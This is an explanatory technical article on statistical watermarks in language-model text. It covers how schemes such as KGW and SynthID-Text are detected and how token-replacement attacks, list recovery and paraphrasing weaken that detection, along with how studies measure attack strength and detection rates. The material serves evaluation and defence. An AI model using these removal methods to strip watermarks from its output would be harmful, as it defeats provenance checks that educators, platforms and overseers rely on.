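# Token-Replacement Attacks on LLM Text Watermarks and How Robustness Is Measured Across Attack Strengths

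## How a statistical watermark is written into text and detected

A statistical text watermark is a hidden pattern in the words a large language model chooses. The text reads normally, but anyone with the secret key can test whether the model wrote it, with a stated chance of error. People want such tests mostly to detect academic cheating and mass-produced propaganda, and to keep machine-written text out of the training data for new models. Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would also carry a watermark, to comply with the EU's AI Act.

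The watermark signal consists of word choices, so changing the words weakens it. In a token-replacement attack, an attacker replaces a fraction of the tokens (words or word pieces) with others and leaves the rest in place. Whether the test can still detect the watermark depends on the signal's original strength and on how much the evidence from each word depends on its neighbours.

### Tokens and sampling

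A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, put a typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more. At every step the model gives each token in the vocabulary a score, the logit, which depends on all the text so far. A function called softmax turns the logits l into probabilities:

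p(k) = exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_i)

A sampler then draws one token at random with those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model starts on the next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Aaronson points out in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a 2022 talk on his work at OpenAI, that any temperature above zero will usually give different text each time for the same prompt.

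Watermarking uses that random draw. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey" about equally well. A random number normally decides between them, but in a watermarking scheme a secret key influences or determines the choice. When only one continuation fits, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", there is no choice for the key to influence. Researchers measure how much choice there is as entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it. Low-entropy text carries little watermark under any scheme.

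### The KGW scheme

Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the scheme that later researchers usually use as a baseline. Later work named it KGW, after the surname initials of the paper's first three authors. The scheme produces each token in five steps.

1. The model computes its logits for the next token as usual.
2. The program feeds the previous token and the secret key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. This number seeds a random number generator.
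3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The program adds a constant δ, the bias, to the logit of every green token and applies softmax.
5. The sampler draws the next token from the altered probabilities.

The bias has a large effect where several tokens are plausible and little effect where one token is nearly certain. If the green tokens together hold probability q before the bias δ is added, they hold q·e^δ / (q·e^δ + 1 − q) afterward. Take δ = 2, so that e^δ is about 7.39. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50% and only "grey" is green, "grey" rises to 88%. If a red token has a probability of 99% and green tokens share the remaining 1%, the green share rises only to about 7%, so the red token is still nearly always chosen. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a hard version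 that forbids red tokens altogether. It can be detected from only sixteen tokens, but it can rule out "Obama" after "Barack".

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. This matters because people seldom publish the prompt with the answer. For each token, the detector hashes the preceding token with the key to rebuild the green list that the generator would have used there, and checks whether the token is on it. It then counts the green tokens.

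The detector receives characters and has to split them into tokens again, and the result can differ from the tokens the model generated. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "nobody" as "no" plus "body" while the detector reads it as a single token. With Llama-2-7b, 33.6% of the paper's 200-token texts had at least one such mismatch, though the mismatches affected only about 0.2% of tokens. They can slightly weaken the evidence for a watermark even in text that no one has attacked.

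### The test, on a passage of 200 tokens

Let T be the number of tokens and G the number of green ones. The test begins from a supposition, the null hypothesis, that whoever wrote the text knew nothing of the green lists. Each token is then green with probability γ, so G averages γT, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds that average:

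z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

A passage of T = 200 tokens is roughly 150 English words. Under a scheme with γ = 0.5, an average of 100 of those tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.07. If G = 150 are green, then z = (150 − 100)/√50 ≈ 7.07.

The p-value is the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high as this passage. For z = 7.07, the normal curve gives a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻¹³. The exact binomial calculation, which treats the 200 tokens as tosses of a fair coin, gives about 4 × 10⁻¹³. This twofold difference hardly matters here, but it can matter for short texts and strict thresholds. *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the exact binomial sum for its scheme, MCMARK. The chance that a human wrote the passage is a different quantity from the p-value, because it also depends on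 how much watermarked text is in circulation, which the test does not measure.

The detector flags a text as watermarked when its score exceeds a threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4, which for 200 tokens and γ = 0.5 means at least 129 green tokens. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unwatermarked texts that exceed the threshold. Here it is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so testing a million human-written essays should wrongly flag about thirty on average. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts that exceed the threshold.

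The FPR follows from the null hypothesis, but researchers have to measure the TPR because it depends on the model, the prompts, the text length and δ. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B continue news articles for about 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5. The test detected 98.4% of roughly 500 watermarked texts at δ = 2 and 76.7% at δ = 1. Raising the threshold to z > 5 lowered these rates to 97.8% and 50.4%. The researchers saw no false positives in these runs, but about 500 texts are far too few to check an FPR of three in 100,000. Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR, so a TPR is only meaningful alongside its FPR. Papers usually report TPR at a fixed FPR, sometimes with AUC or a median p-value.

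A count of 150 is realistic for these settings. The watermarked texts in that experiment averaged 159.5 green tokens, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues also proved a floor for the expected number. They use a quantity they call spike entropy,

S = Σ p_k / (1 + c·p_k)

where c is a constant fixed by γ and δ, about 0.76 here. S is close to 1 when the probability spreads thinly over many tokens, and falls to 1/(1 + c) when a single token has all of it. The expected share of green tokens is at least γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ) times the average of S. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 the first factor is 0.881. Their texts had an average S of 0.807, and over 200 tokens this makes 142.2. At a position where the model is certain, the product drops to exactly γ, the rate for text without a watermark.

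Individual scores can differ widely from the average, however. At the same settings, a passage about the Bee Gees scored z = 12.73, while a sports story that the model had reproduced almost word for word from a human original scored −1.13, too low to be detected at any practical threshold.

The z-score depends on the text's length as well as its bias toward green tokens. If g is the green share G/T, then z = √T·(g − γ)/√(γ(1−γ)). With γ = 0.5, a text that is 75% green scores 3.5 at 50 tokens, 7.07 at 200 and 14.1 at 800, so the 50-token text fails the z > 4 test despite having the same bias. A small green list helps with short texts because each green token is less likely to occur by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a 36-token passage with γ = 0.25 that has 28 green tokens, where chance would give 9, and its z-score is above 7.

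The test also assumes that tokens are green independently of each other, which isn't true when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that uses the full name thirty times gains thirty green tokens from one random assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to fix this by counting each distinct pair of tokens only once.

### Where the randomness comes from

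A detector must be able to reconstruct the random choices used to generate the text. The main schemes make this possible in three ways.

KGW, DiPmark and MCMARK hash the tokens that precede the current one. The context width h is the number of preceding tokens that go into the hash, so the five steps above have h = 1. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which was built for Gemini and uses h = 4. Anthropic has based Claude's watermark on SynthID-Text. With a small h, an attacker can recover the lists by tabulating which tokens tend to follow which. Recovering all of them by brute force means sending the detector |V|^(1+h) tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens at h = 1 and 50,000 times as many at h = 2. With a large h, one altered token spoils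 the lists at h later positions, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues call attack amplification. They recommend h = 2 or 3. They also describe a variant that looks back over h tokens but uses only one of them, chosen pseudorandomly, along with the current token. Changing one token then disturbs each of the next h positions with probability 1/h.

Unigram, the scheme in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023), uses no context, so h = 0. It draws a single green list from the key and uses it at every position, with the same δ and z-score as KGW. (The paper counts the token itself, so its K = 1 is h = 0 and its K = 2 is KGW with h = 1.) Editing one token cannot change the colour of another, and even shuffling the sentences leaves G unchanged. However, an attacker who sees enough output can notice which words appear too often and guess the list. Zhao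 and colleagues accept this, arguing that robustness matters more in practice, and suggest changing the list occasionally. A fixed list also makes repetition a bigger problem, since a common word has the same colour every time it appears.

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes two schemes, ITS-edit and EXP-edit, whose randomness comes from outside the text. The provider and the detector share a long secret list of random entries, 256 of them in the robustness experiments. The generator starts at a random point in the list and uses one entry per token. The detector does not know the starting point, so it compares the text with the list at each possible one and keeps the best match. The "edit" versions also let the detector skip a token or an entry for a small penalty, so that one inserted word does not misalign everything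 after it.

ITS-edit and EXP-edit estimate their p-values by simulation. The detector repeats the fit with thousands of freshly drawn random lists and counts how often one fits the text as well as the secret list does. With 5,000 comparisons the p-value cannot go below about 0.0002, so papers that compare schemes at very strict false positive rates have no figure for these two. Detection also takes longer as the secret list grows, and the list must be long if the provider wants to avoid reusing entries.

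### Biased, unbiased and sampling-based schemes

KGW and Unigram are biased, meaning that they change what the model tends to write even when averaged over all possible keys. Suppose one token has probability 90% and the only alternative has 10%, and each is independently green or red with equal probability. With δ = 2, the first token's probability falls to about 83% on average.

An unbiased scheme preserves the model's own probabilities when averaged over keys. γ-reweight, DiPmark, STA-1 and MCMARK do this by raising some probabilities under one key and lowering them by the same amount under another. In the simplest form of MCMARK, if red tokens have a total probability of 30% and green tokens 70%, half the keys raise red to 60% and the other half raise green to 100%. The averages stay at 30% and 70%, but the token now has an 80% chance of falling in the list its key picked, compared with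 50% without the watermark. Unbiased schemes usually have a weaker signal than biased ones. On unattacked Llama-2 text at an FPR of 1%, Chen and colleagues measured a TPR of 99.3% for KGW, a biased scheme, at δ = 2 and 89.2% for γ-reweight.

*An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking* (2025) also classifies sampling-based schemes as unbiased. These schemes leave the model's token probabilities unchanged and replace the random choice of token with a pseudorandom one. The Gumbel trick, which Aaronson proposed in 2022 and EXP-edit borrows, uses the key to give every token i a pseudorandom number ξ_i between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the smallest −log(ξ_i)/p_i. Each token is chosen with probability exactly p_i, and the chosen tokens tend to have large ξ values, which the detector can look up and add together.

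SynthID-Text selects each token through a tournament among 2^m candidates drawn from the model's distribution. In each of m rounds, a keyed function scores every remaining candidate 0 or 1, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, and their detector averages the scores of the tokens in the text. The scheme is unbiased with two candidates per match, but using more than two makes it biased and the watermark easier to detect.

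*TTMARK* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a common form of the test for all of these schemes. If a token's score has mean μ and standard deviation σ in unwatermarked text, then z = (S − μT) / (σ√T), where S is the total score over T tokens. In KGW, a green token scores 1, a red one scores 0, and μ = γ.

Authors disagree about what counts as "unbiased". The averaging argument covers one draw with fresh randomness, but a scheme that hashes the context reuses its randomness whenever the context repeats. When Kuditipudi and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B for lists while using the Gumbel trick with h = 1, every comma led to the same pseudorandom numbers, and the lists degenerated into repetition. They therefore do not count hashed schemes as distortion-free, their word for unbiased. Dathathri and colleagues switch the watermark off wherever a context has already occurred in the response, which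 makes their scheme unbiased over a whole text as well as over a single token.

### What replacing one token does

Suppose a model with a KGW watermark writes this sentence:

*The river rose quickly after the storm and flooded the lower road.*

An attacker changes one word:

*The river rose rapidly after the storm and flooded the lower road.*

In this example, each word is one token, h = 1, and the attacker replaces "quickly" with "rapidly". The detector checks "rapidly" against the same green list that the generator used for "quickly", because both words follow "rose". The watermark favoured that list when the model picked "quickly", but the attacker chose "rapidly" without seeing it, so "rapidly" is green only with probability γ. The next word, "after", is also green only with probability γ, because the detector hashes "rapidly" to get its green list, while the generator hashed "quickly".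 The replacement does not affect detection from "the" onwards.

If both words were originally green and γ = 0.5, the swap removes one green token on average, lowering the 200-token passage's z-score by 0.14. An attacker who had the key could choose a synonym that turns both words red, lowering it by 0.28. Replacing "quickly" affects more or fewer words depending on where the scheme gets its randomness.

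| Scheme | Source of randomness | Effect on the model's distribution | Words whose evidence the swap resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, h = 1 | hash of 1 preceding token | biased | rapidly, after |
| DiPmark, MCMARK | hash of h preceding tokens | unbiased | rapidly and the next h words |
| SynthID-Text, h = 4 | hash of 4 preceding tokens | unbiased with two competitors per match | rapidly, after, the, storm, and |
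| Unigram | one fixed list | biased | rapidly |
| ITS-edit, EXP-edit | secret sequence | unbiased | rapidly |

Because replacing a word can also affect its neighbours, the damage can be worse than the number of changed words suggests. Zhao and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces every other token of a KGW text with a synonym. Half of the original words remain, but each now follows a different word from the one it followed during generation, so the detector cannot rebuild any of the lists it needs. Under Unigram, the unchanged words keep their original colours after the same edit.

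## How attack strength and detection are measured

A robustness result pairs an attack strength ε, the fraction of tokens replaced, with a measure of how well the detector still works. Research teams determine both numbers in different ways, so two teams can report results for ε = 0.3 after damaging their texts by quite different amounts. The same detector scores can also look like near-perfect detection on one measure and failure on another.

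### What ε counts

In the simplest case, an attacker replaces εT tokens in a text of T tokens. At ε = 0.3, the attacker replaces 60 tokens in a 200-token passage. Implementing the attack also requires several choices that ε doesn't determine.

The program can replace exactly εT tokens at random positions, or it can visit every token and replace it with probability ε. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) uses the second method, as do Yan and Murawaki. The number of replacements then varies from text to text around an average of εT, with a standard deviation of √(Tε(1−ε)). For 200 tokens and ε = 0.3, the average is 60 replacements and the standard deviation is 6.5, so about 95% of texts have between 47 and 73 tokens replaced, a realised ε of 0.24 to 0.36. For 35-token texts, the same range is 0.15 to 0.45. Compared with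 replacing exactly εT tokens, the average detector score barely changes, but the scores spread out more because some texts lose much more evidence than others. A program that picks positions one at a time, and may pick the same position twice, replaces fewer tokens than intended. At a nominal ε of 0.5, it changes only about 39% of them.

Thesaurus attacks replace words, but detectors count tokens. Rare words usually split into more tokens than common ones, so replacing 30% of the words can change more than 30% of the tokens if the attacker mostly picks long nouns and adjectives. The changed tokens within a word are also adjacent, which reduces the damage to schemes that hash the preceding h tokens. With h = 1, three separate token replacements disrupt the watermark signal at six positions, because each one also changes the green list of the next token. Replacing a single three-token word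 disrupts only four. With h = 4, the counts are fifteen and seven. The same ε therefore does less damage when the replaced tokens are adjacent.

Tokenizers also differ between models. If a second language model suggests the replacements, it may split the text into different tokens from the model that wrote it, so 30% of one model's tokens may not be 30% of the other's. Yan and Murawaki avoid this by attacking each text with the model that generated it. Even then, the detector has to tokenize the edited text again. This seldom causes trouble in fluent, unattacked text, but random word pieces are much more likely to be regrouped into different tokens. Typos can have a similar effect, because one wrong letter can split a familiar word from one token into several. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes typos among the word-level attacks in WaterPark, its benchmark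 for running the same attacks against many schemes.

Attempts to replace a token can also fail. A thesaurus has no entry for "the" or "Barack", and a language model may not produce an alternative. If the program counts attempts and 60% of them succeed, an ε of 0.3 means that only 18% of the tokens change. If it keeps trying until 30% of the tokens have changed, ε is accurate, but only words that have substitutes are replaced.

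The gap between the nominal and actual replacement rates can be large when a model proposes the new token. Yan and Murawaki select tokens with probability ε and draw each replacement from the original model, given the text to the left. Unless the program forbids it, the model can draw the same token again. The chance of this is the probability the model originally gave the token. In their own experiments, Kuditipudi and colleagues measured an average of 0.33 for news text from OPT-1.3B, 0.41 for news text from LLaMA-7B and 0.72 for answers from Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions. This kind of attack would leave about 41% of the selected tokens unchanged in the LLaMA-7B text, so a nominal ε of 0.4 would come to about 0.24. On the Alpaca-7B answers, it would come to about 0.11. These figures are rough because earlier replacements change the context for later ones, but the same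 ε still describes rather different attacks on the two models' text.

### What replaces the token

The crudest substitute is a token drawn uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary. Kuditipudi and colleagues used this method to vary the damage systematically. It almost never redraws the original token, so the realised ε matches the nominal one. But at ε = 0.3, nearly every sentence contains several words or fragments that make no sense. Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the edited text evades the detector and keeps its meaning, and random replacement can't do both at any substantial ε.

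Synonyms and model suggestions keep the text readable, but the replacements aren't spread evenly across it. They succeed mostly at high-entropy positions, where several words would fit and the watermark had room to influence the choice. Where only one word fits, the attack leaves the token alone, but that token carried little evidence of the watermark. A realised ε of 0.2 from a model's suggestions should therefore remove more of the watermark than 0.2 from random positions. This partly offsets the shortfall from redrawn tokens, by an amount that depends on the text.

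Some researchers also use ε for edits that aren't replacements. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DiPmark, counts insertions, substitutions and deletions together in one experiment. It also reports a paraphrasing attack at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, next to random modification at the same values. Insertions, substitutions and deletions do different amounts of damage. With h = 1, a replaced token spoils the evidence of two original tokens, while an inserted token spoils only the evidence of the token after it but also adds an uninformative token to the count.

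Insertions and deletions also change the length of the text, which affects the z-score. Kuditipudi and colleagues hold the length constant. After inserting tokens, they pass only the first 35 to the detector, and before deleting tokens, they generate extra ones so that at least 35 remain. Their insertion results therefore include the loss of original tokens that the insertions pushed beyond the first 35.

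Paraphrasing attacks use another scale. Liang and colleagues use Dipper, a language model that rewrites whole passages, and label each attack by the percentage of the wording Dipper is told to change and the percentage of the text it is told to reorder. A Dipper setting of 40 is an instruction to the paraphraser, so it can't be read as ε = 0.4.

The published protocols below all describe an attack of strength ε, but they differ in nearly everything else.

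| Study | ε | What happens to the tokens | Texts | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | a share ε replaced | 1,000 from Llama-2 | median p-value; TPR at 0.1% FPR |
| Fernandez and colleagues | 0.3 | each replaced with probability ε, to imitate synonym swaps | 10,000 chat replies from Guanaco-7B | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | random modification; paraphrasing | about 500 from Llama-2, 260 tokens each | AUC |
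| Yan and Murawaki | 0.2, 0.4 | each redrawn from the original model with probability ε | 500 from each of three models, 200 tokens each | mean score; AUC |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | a range that includes 0.4 to 0.5 | a share ε replaced by uniformly random tokens | 500 from each of two models, 35 tokens each | median p-value |

Chen and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Yan and Murawaki all tested ε = 0.2, but their results can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues measured TPR, Wu and colleagues measured AUC after random edits, and Yan and Murawaki measured AUC after the model had redrawn tokens.

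Researchers could remove much of the uncertainty about ε by also reporting the share of tokens that actually differ after the attack, counted with the detector's tokenizer. Liang and colleagues report a similar measure, word error rate, which is the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the number of words. They use it to judge how much an attack changed the wording, but it can also serve as a measure of the attack strength actually reached.

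### Four measures of detection

An attack experiment produces a detector score for each watermarked text and, usually, for a set of unwatermarked ones. Researchers then summarize these scores with one or two numbers.

The mean z-score is the easiest measure to compute. It shows how far an attack has lowered the scores for a single scheme and text length, but it can't be used to compare different schemes or lengths. On unattacked Llama-2 text, Yan and Murawaki report a mean score of 21.4 for a scheme based on the Gumbel trick and 7.6 for KGW, yet KGW separated watermarked from unwatermarked texts better, with an AUC of 0.996 against 0.952. They warn that their scores are not comparable between types of watermark. The mean also hides the spread of scores, so a few texts with very high scores can offset many that the detector misses.

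The median p-value is the middle value when the watermarked texts are ranked by p-value. Kuditipudi and colleagues interpret it as the significance level at which the detector catches half the texts. If the median is 0.001, a detector that accepts one false alarm in a thousand catches half of them. The median p-value works for any scheme with a valid test, which makes it more portable than a mean score, but it describes only the middle of the distribution. Chen and colleagues measured a median of 0.0004 for ITS-edit on unattacked text, but its TPR at an FPR of 1% was only 61.8%, so nearly two in five texts had p-values above 0.01.

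Comparing very small median p-values can also exaggerate differences that no user would notice. In the same experiment, KGW at δ = 2 had a median p-value of 6.6 × 10⁻²² and MCMARK had 8.1 × 10⁻³⁰, about 80 million times smaller. At an FPR of 0.01%, KGW detected 97.8% of the texts and MCMARK 97.7%. Once the typical p-value is far below any threshold that people would use, the detection rate depends on how many texts have unusually weak watermark signals. A smaller median can still indicate robustness, however, because an attack has to raise the typical p-value further before the text goes undetected.

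AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold, so nobody has to choose one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUC equals the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one. It also equals the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, which is a weakness because it includes FPRs too high for practical use.

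To measure TPR at a fixed FPR, researchers choose a false alarm rate that the user can accept, set the detection threshold so that this share of unwatermarked texts would exceed it, and then measure the share of watermarked texts that score above it. Benchmarks commonly use an FPR of 1%, as Liang and colleagues do throughout WaterPark. At that rate, a university that ran the detector on 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them. Fernandez and colleagues, who are concerned about false accusations of cheating, use 0.001%, which would wrongly flag about one essay in 100,000.

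### One attack on four measures

Suppose an attack lowers the mean z-score of 200-token KGW texts from 7.07 to 3.46. Unwatermarked texts have a mean z-score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the attacked texts' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that both sets of scores are normally distributed.

Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The difference between one attacked text's score and one unwatermarked text's score then has a mean of 3.46 and a standard deviation of √2, so

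AUC = Φ(3.46/√2) = Φ(2.45) ≈ 0.993

The TPR is the share of attacked texts that score above the detection threshold, Φ(3.46 − threshold). The thresholds are z = 2.33 for an FPR of 1%, 3.09 for 0.1% and 4.26 for 0.001%, which give TPRs of 87%, 64% and 21%. The median p-value is about 0.00027, which corresponds to z = 3.46.

An attack can greatly reduce detection at strict thresholds while leaving the AUC high. Here the AUC is still 0.993 after the attack, but a detector that allows one false alarm in 100,000 now misses almost four in five attacked texts. Before the attack, it would have caught more than 99% of them. AUC averages the TPR over every false positive rate (FPR), so strict thresholds hardly count towards it. FPRs below 1% make up only one hundredth of the area, so a detector that caught nothing in that range and everything above it would still have an AUC of 0.99. Most of the area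 comes from thresholds at which the detector would flag 10%, 40% or 80% of human writing, which is too much for practical use.

Real scores also vary more than this example assumes. In the experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues described earlier, unattacked texts at δ = 2 had an average z of about 8.4. With a standard deviation of 1, practically none would have fallen below 4, but 1.6% did. A standard deviation of about 2 would explain that. The table repeats the calculation with this wider spread and the same mean of 3.46.

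| Measure | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean z | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Median p-value | 0.00027 | 0.00027 |
| AUC | 0.993 | 0.939 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 87% | 71% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 64% | 57% |
| TPR at 0.001% FPR | 21% | 34% |

The mean and the median are the same in both cases. AUC is clearly higher for the narrow distribution, and so is the TPR at a 1% false positive rate, but at 0.001% the TPR is higher for the wide one. The strictest threshold is above the average score, so only texts with unusually high scores pass it, and a wider spread produces more of them. A ranking of schemes by AUC can therefore reverse at the false positive rates that matter for accusing someone.

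The gap between two watermarks can depend on the FPR at which they are compared. On unattacked text, Chen and colleagues found that KGW at δ = 1 and EXP-edit had similar TPRs at an FPR of 1%, 86.9% and 89.0%. At an FPR of 0.1%, KGW's TPR fell to 74.4%, while EXP-edit's fell only to 86.4%. With only the results at 1%, the two would have seemed about equal.

### Whether the false positive rate is the stated one

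A TPR reported at a 1% FPR is misleading if the true FPR is 3%. A test is calibrated when unwatermarked texts produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that 1% of them fall below 0.01 and 0.1% below 0.001. To check this, researchers run the detector on text known to have no watermark and count the false positives.

Wu and colleagues did this with 500 unwatermarked texts of 260 tokens. At a nominal FPR of 10%, the z-test raised 56 false alarms (11.2%), which is close enough. At a nominal 1% it raised 12, or 2.4%, where it should have raised about five. They attribute the excess to the normal curve, which only approximates the distribution of the green count. They therefore replace the z-test with an upper bound on the p-value that holds for any text length:

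p ≤ exp(−T · KL(g‖γ)), where KL(g‖γ) = g ln(g/γ) + (1−g) ln((1−g)/(1−γ))

Here g is the green share of the text and γ is the share expected by chance. Wu and colleagues use γ for the red share, so their formulas look different. With this bound, they counted 4 false alarms in 500 (0.8%) at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, though their table lists 0.5%.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a text that has 57 green tokens out of 100, at γ = 0.5. Its z-score is 1.4, which gives a p-value of about 0.08, while the bound gives 0.37. They conclude that the z-test would wrongly flag this text at an FPR of 10%. But neither the approximation nor the bound is needed here, because the exact binomial probability of 57 or more green tokens is easy to compute and is about 0.097. The z-test somewhat understates the p-value, but the exact test would also flag the text at 10%, and the bound overstates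 the p-value nearly fourfold.

The bound is thus safe but conservative, so it detects fewer watermarked texts than the exact test. For 200 tokens at a nominal FPR of 1%, the exact test requires 117 green tokens and the bound requires 122. In the worked case above, with a standard deviation of 1, that higher threshold would cut the TPR from 87% to about two thirds. Two papers reporting "TPR at 1% FPR" can therefore differ by twenty percentage points only because one used the bound.

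The normal approximation also explains little of the excess that Wu and colleagues observed. For 260 tokens and γ = 0.5, the exact chance that an unwatermarked text passes the z-test's 1% threshold is about 1.1%, or between five and six texts in 500. Twelve or more would occur by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. Something else probably raised the scores, and a much larger experiment suggests what it was.

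Fernandez and colleagues took 100,000 Wikipedia texts in several languages, cut each to 256 tokens and tested them under ten different keys, which gave a million results for each setting. With γ = 0.25, the z-test's false positive rate was far above the nominal rate, especially at strict thresholds. The gap narrowed as the context width h grew, but they estimate that h would have to be well above 8 for the p-values to be reliable, and a watermark with a context that wide is very fragile. Replacing the normal approximation with the exact binomial probability lowered the false positive rates, but they were still too high.

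The remaining cause was repetition. One of their examples is a short Wikipedia entry on a genus of insects, followed by a long run of line breaks. With h = 2, every line break after the first few follows the same two tokens, so all of them get the same colour, like the repeated "Obama" in the earlier example. The entry had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ even though it had no watermark. The bound of Wu and colleagues would not have helped, since it also assumes that tokens are green independently of each other. Wu and colleagues found few false alarms in their own check, but that may be more because the bound is loose than because its assumptions hold. If tokens were independent, the threshold they used should have let through about one text in 800, but it let through one in 125.

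Fernandez and colleagues tried two remedies. The detector can skip a token if it has already seen its context, or it can count each combination of context and token once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had proposed. They prefer the second, which keeps more tokens and so detects more watermarked texts. With this rule and the exact binomial probability, the measured false positive rates closely matched the nominal ones, except at h = 0, where the true rate stayed slightly higher. The green list is fixed at h = 0, so if a key happens to colour many frequent words green, every human text scores a little high under that key, and ten keys are too few to average this out.

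Checking a low false positive rate (FPR) empirically requires a large sample. With 500 unwatermarked texts, the smallest observable FPR above zero is 0.2%. Even if none of the 500 raises a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence). Supporting a claim of a 0.001% FPR requires either a test whose calibration is known from theory or several hundred thousand unwatermarked texts. This is why papers sometimes mix theoretical and empirical thresholds in one table. Chen and colleagues compute the threshold from theory for most schemes, but set it from observed scores for ITS-edit and EXP-edit.

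### Permutation tests and their floor

ITS-edit and EXP-edit score a text by its best match with the secret list. The best of many matches doesn't follow a binomial or normal distribution, so Kuditipudi and colleagues instead use a simulation called a permutation test.

1. The detector computes the match between the text and the real secret list.
2. It draws a fresh random list, computes the match again, and repeats this R times.
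3. If k of the R random lists match the text at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(R + 1).

If the author knew nothing of the secret list, the text has no special relation to it. The real list is then one more random list, equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all R + 1. The p-value is therefore calibrated at any text length without a normal approximation. It also remains valid when the text is repetitive, because the text stays fixed while the lists change. A run of line breaks, for example, affects the random matches in the same way as the real one.

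The p-value cannot fall below 1/(R + 1), which is its value when no random list matches as well as the real one and k is 0. With 5,000 draws, this gives the limit of 0.0002 mentioned earlier. Kuditipudi and colleagues used only 500 draws for their tests on Alpaca-7B, so no text could get a p-value below about 0.002, however strong its watermark.

The floor can hide the effect of an attack and make a scheme look weaker than it is. Chen and colleagues report a median p-value of 0.0002 for EXP-edit at every attack strength they tried, while its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 81% to 75%. The median stayed the same because more than half the texts were already at the floor. In their unattacked results, KGW at δ = 1 detected fewer texts than EXP-edit at an FPR of 0.1%, even though its median p-value of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ was about 36 times smaller.

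Estimates near the floor are also coarse. With 5,000 draws, a text has a p-value of 0.001 or less only if at most four random lists match it as well as the real one, so one or two chance matches can change whether it passes.

More draws allow smaller p-values but take longer. Wu and colleagues measured 80 seconds to test one text with this method, against 0.3 seconds for KGW or DiPmark. A p-value of 0.00001 would need twenty times as many draws, or nearly half an hour per text at that speed. In their main experiments, Kuditipudi and colleagues use a shortcut that computes the score once for each of 5,000 human-written news passages and compares every tested text with this shared set. Each new text then needs a single match, but the p-value now measures only whether the text scores unusually well *for a news passage*. A repetitive list or a piece of code could score unusually well without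 a watermark, so the shortcut loses the full test's protection against repetition.

To compare schemes fairly, Kuditipudi and colleagues ran KGW through the same procedure, which gives all the schemes the same p-value floor. Because KGW counts green tokens, its possible p-values are far apart in short texts. With 35 tokens and γ = 0.25, one green token more or less moves the z-score by 0.39, so a tiny change in the data can move KGW's median p-value from one possible value to the next. Small differences in median p-value at that length are therefore weak evidence that one scheme is more robust than another.

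## Theory: how fast random replacement removes the evidence

If an attacker replaces tokens at random, the expected z-score shrinks by a factor that depends only on the attack strength ε and the context width h.

To score one position, the detector reads h + 1 tokens: the token at that position and the h tokens before it, which seed the green list. If all of them are unchanged, the detector rebuilds the list that the generator used, and the token is green with the raised probability g that the watermark gave it. If even one has changed, the detector checks the token against a list that played no part in choosing it, and the token is green only with probability γ. Each token escapes replacement with probability 1 − ε, so the whole group escapes with probability (1 − ε)^(h+1). The expected green share after the attack is therefore

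γ + (1 − ε)^(h+1) · (g − γ)

Before the attack, the green share exceeded γ by g − γ. The attack multiplies that excess by (1 − ε)^(h+1) and leaves the rest of the z-score formula as it was. If z₀ is the score of the unattacked text, then

expected z ≈ (1 − ε)^(h+1) · z₀

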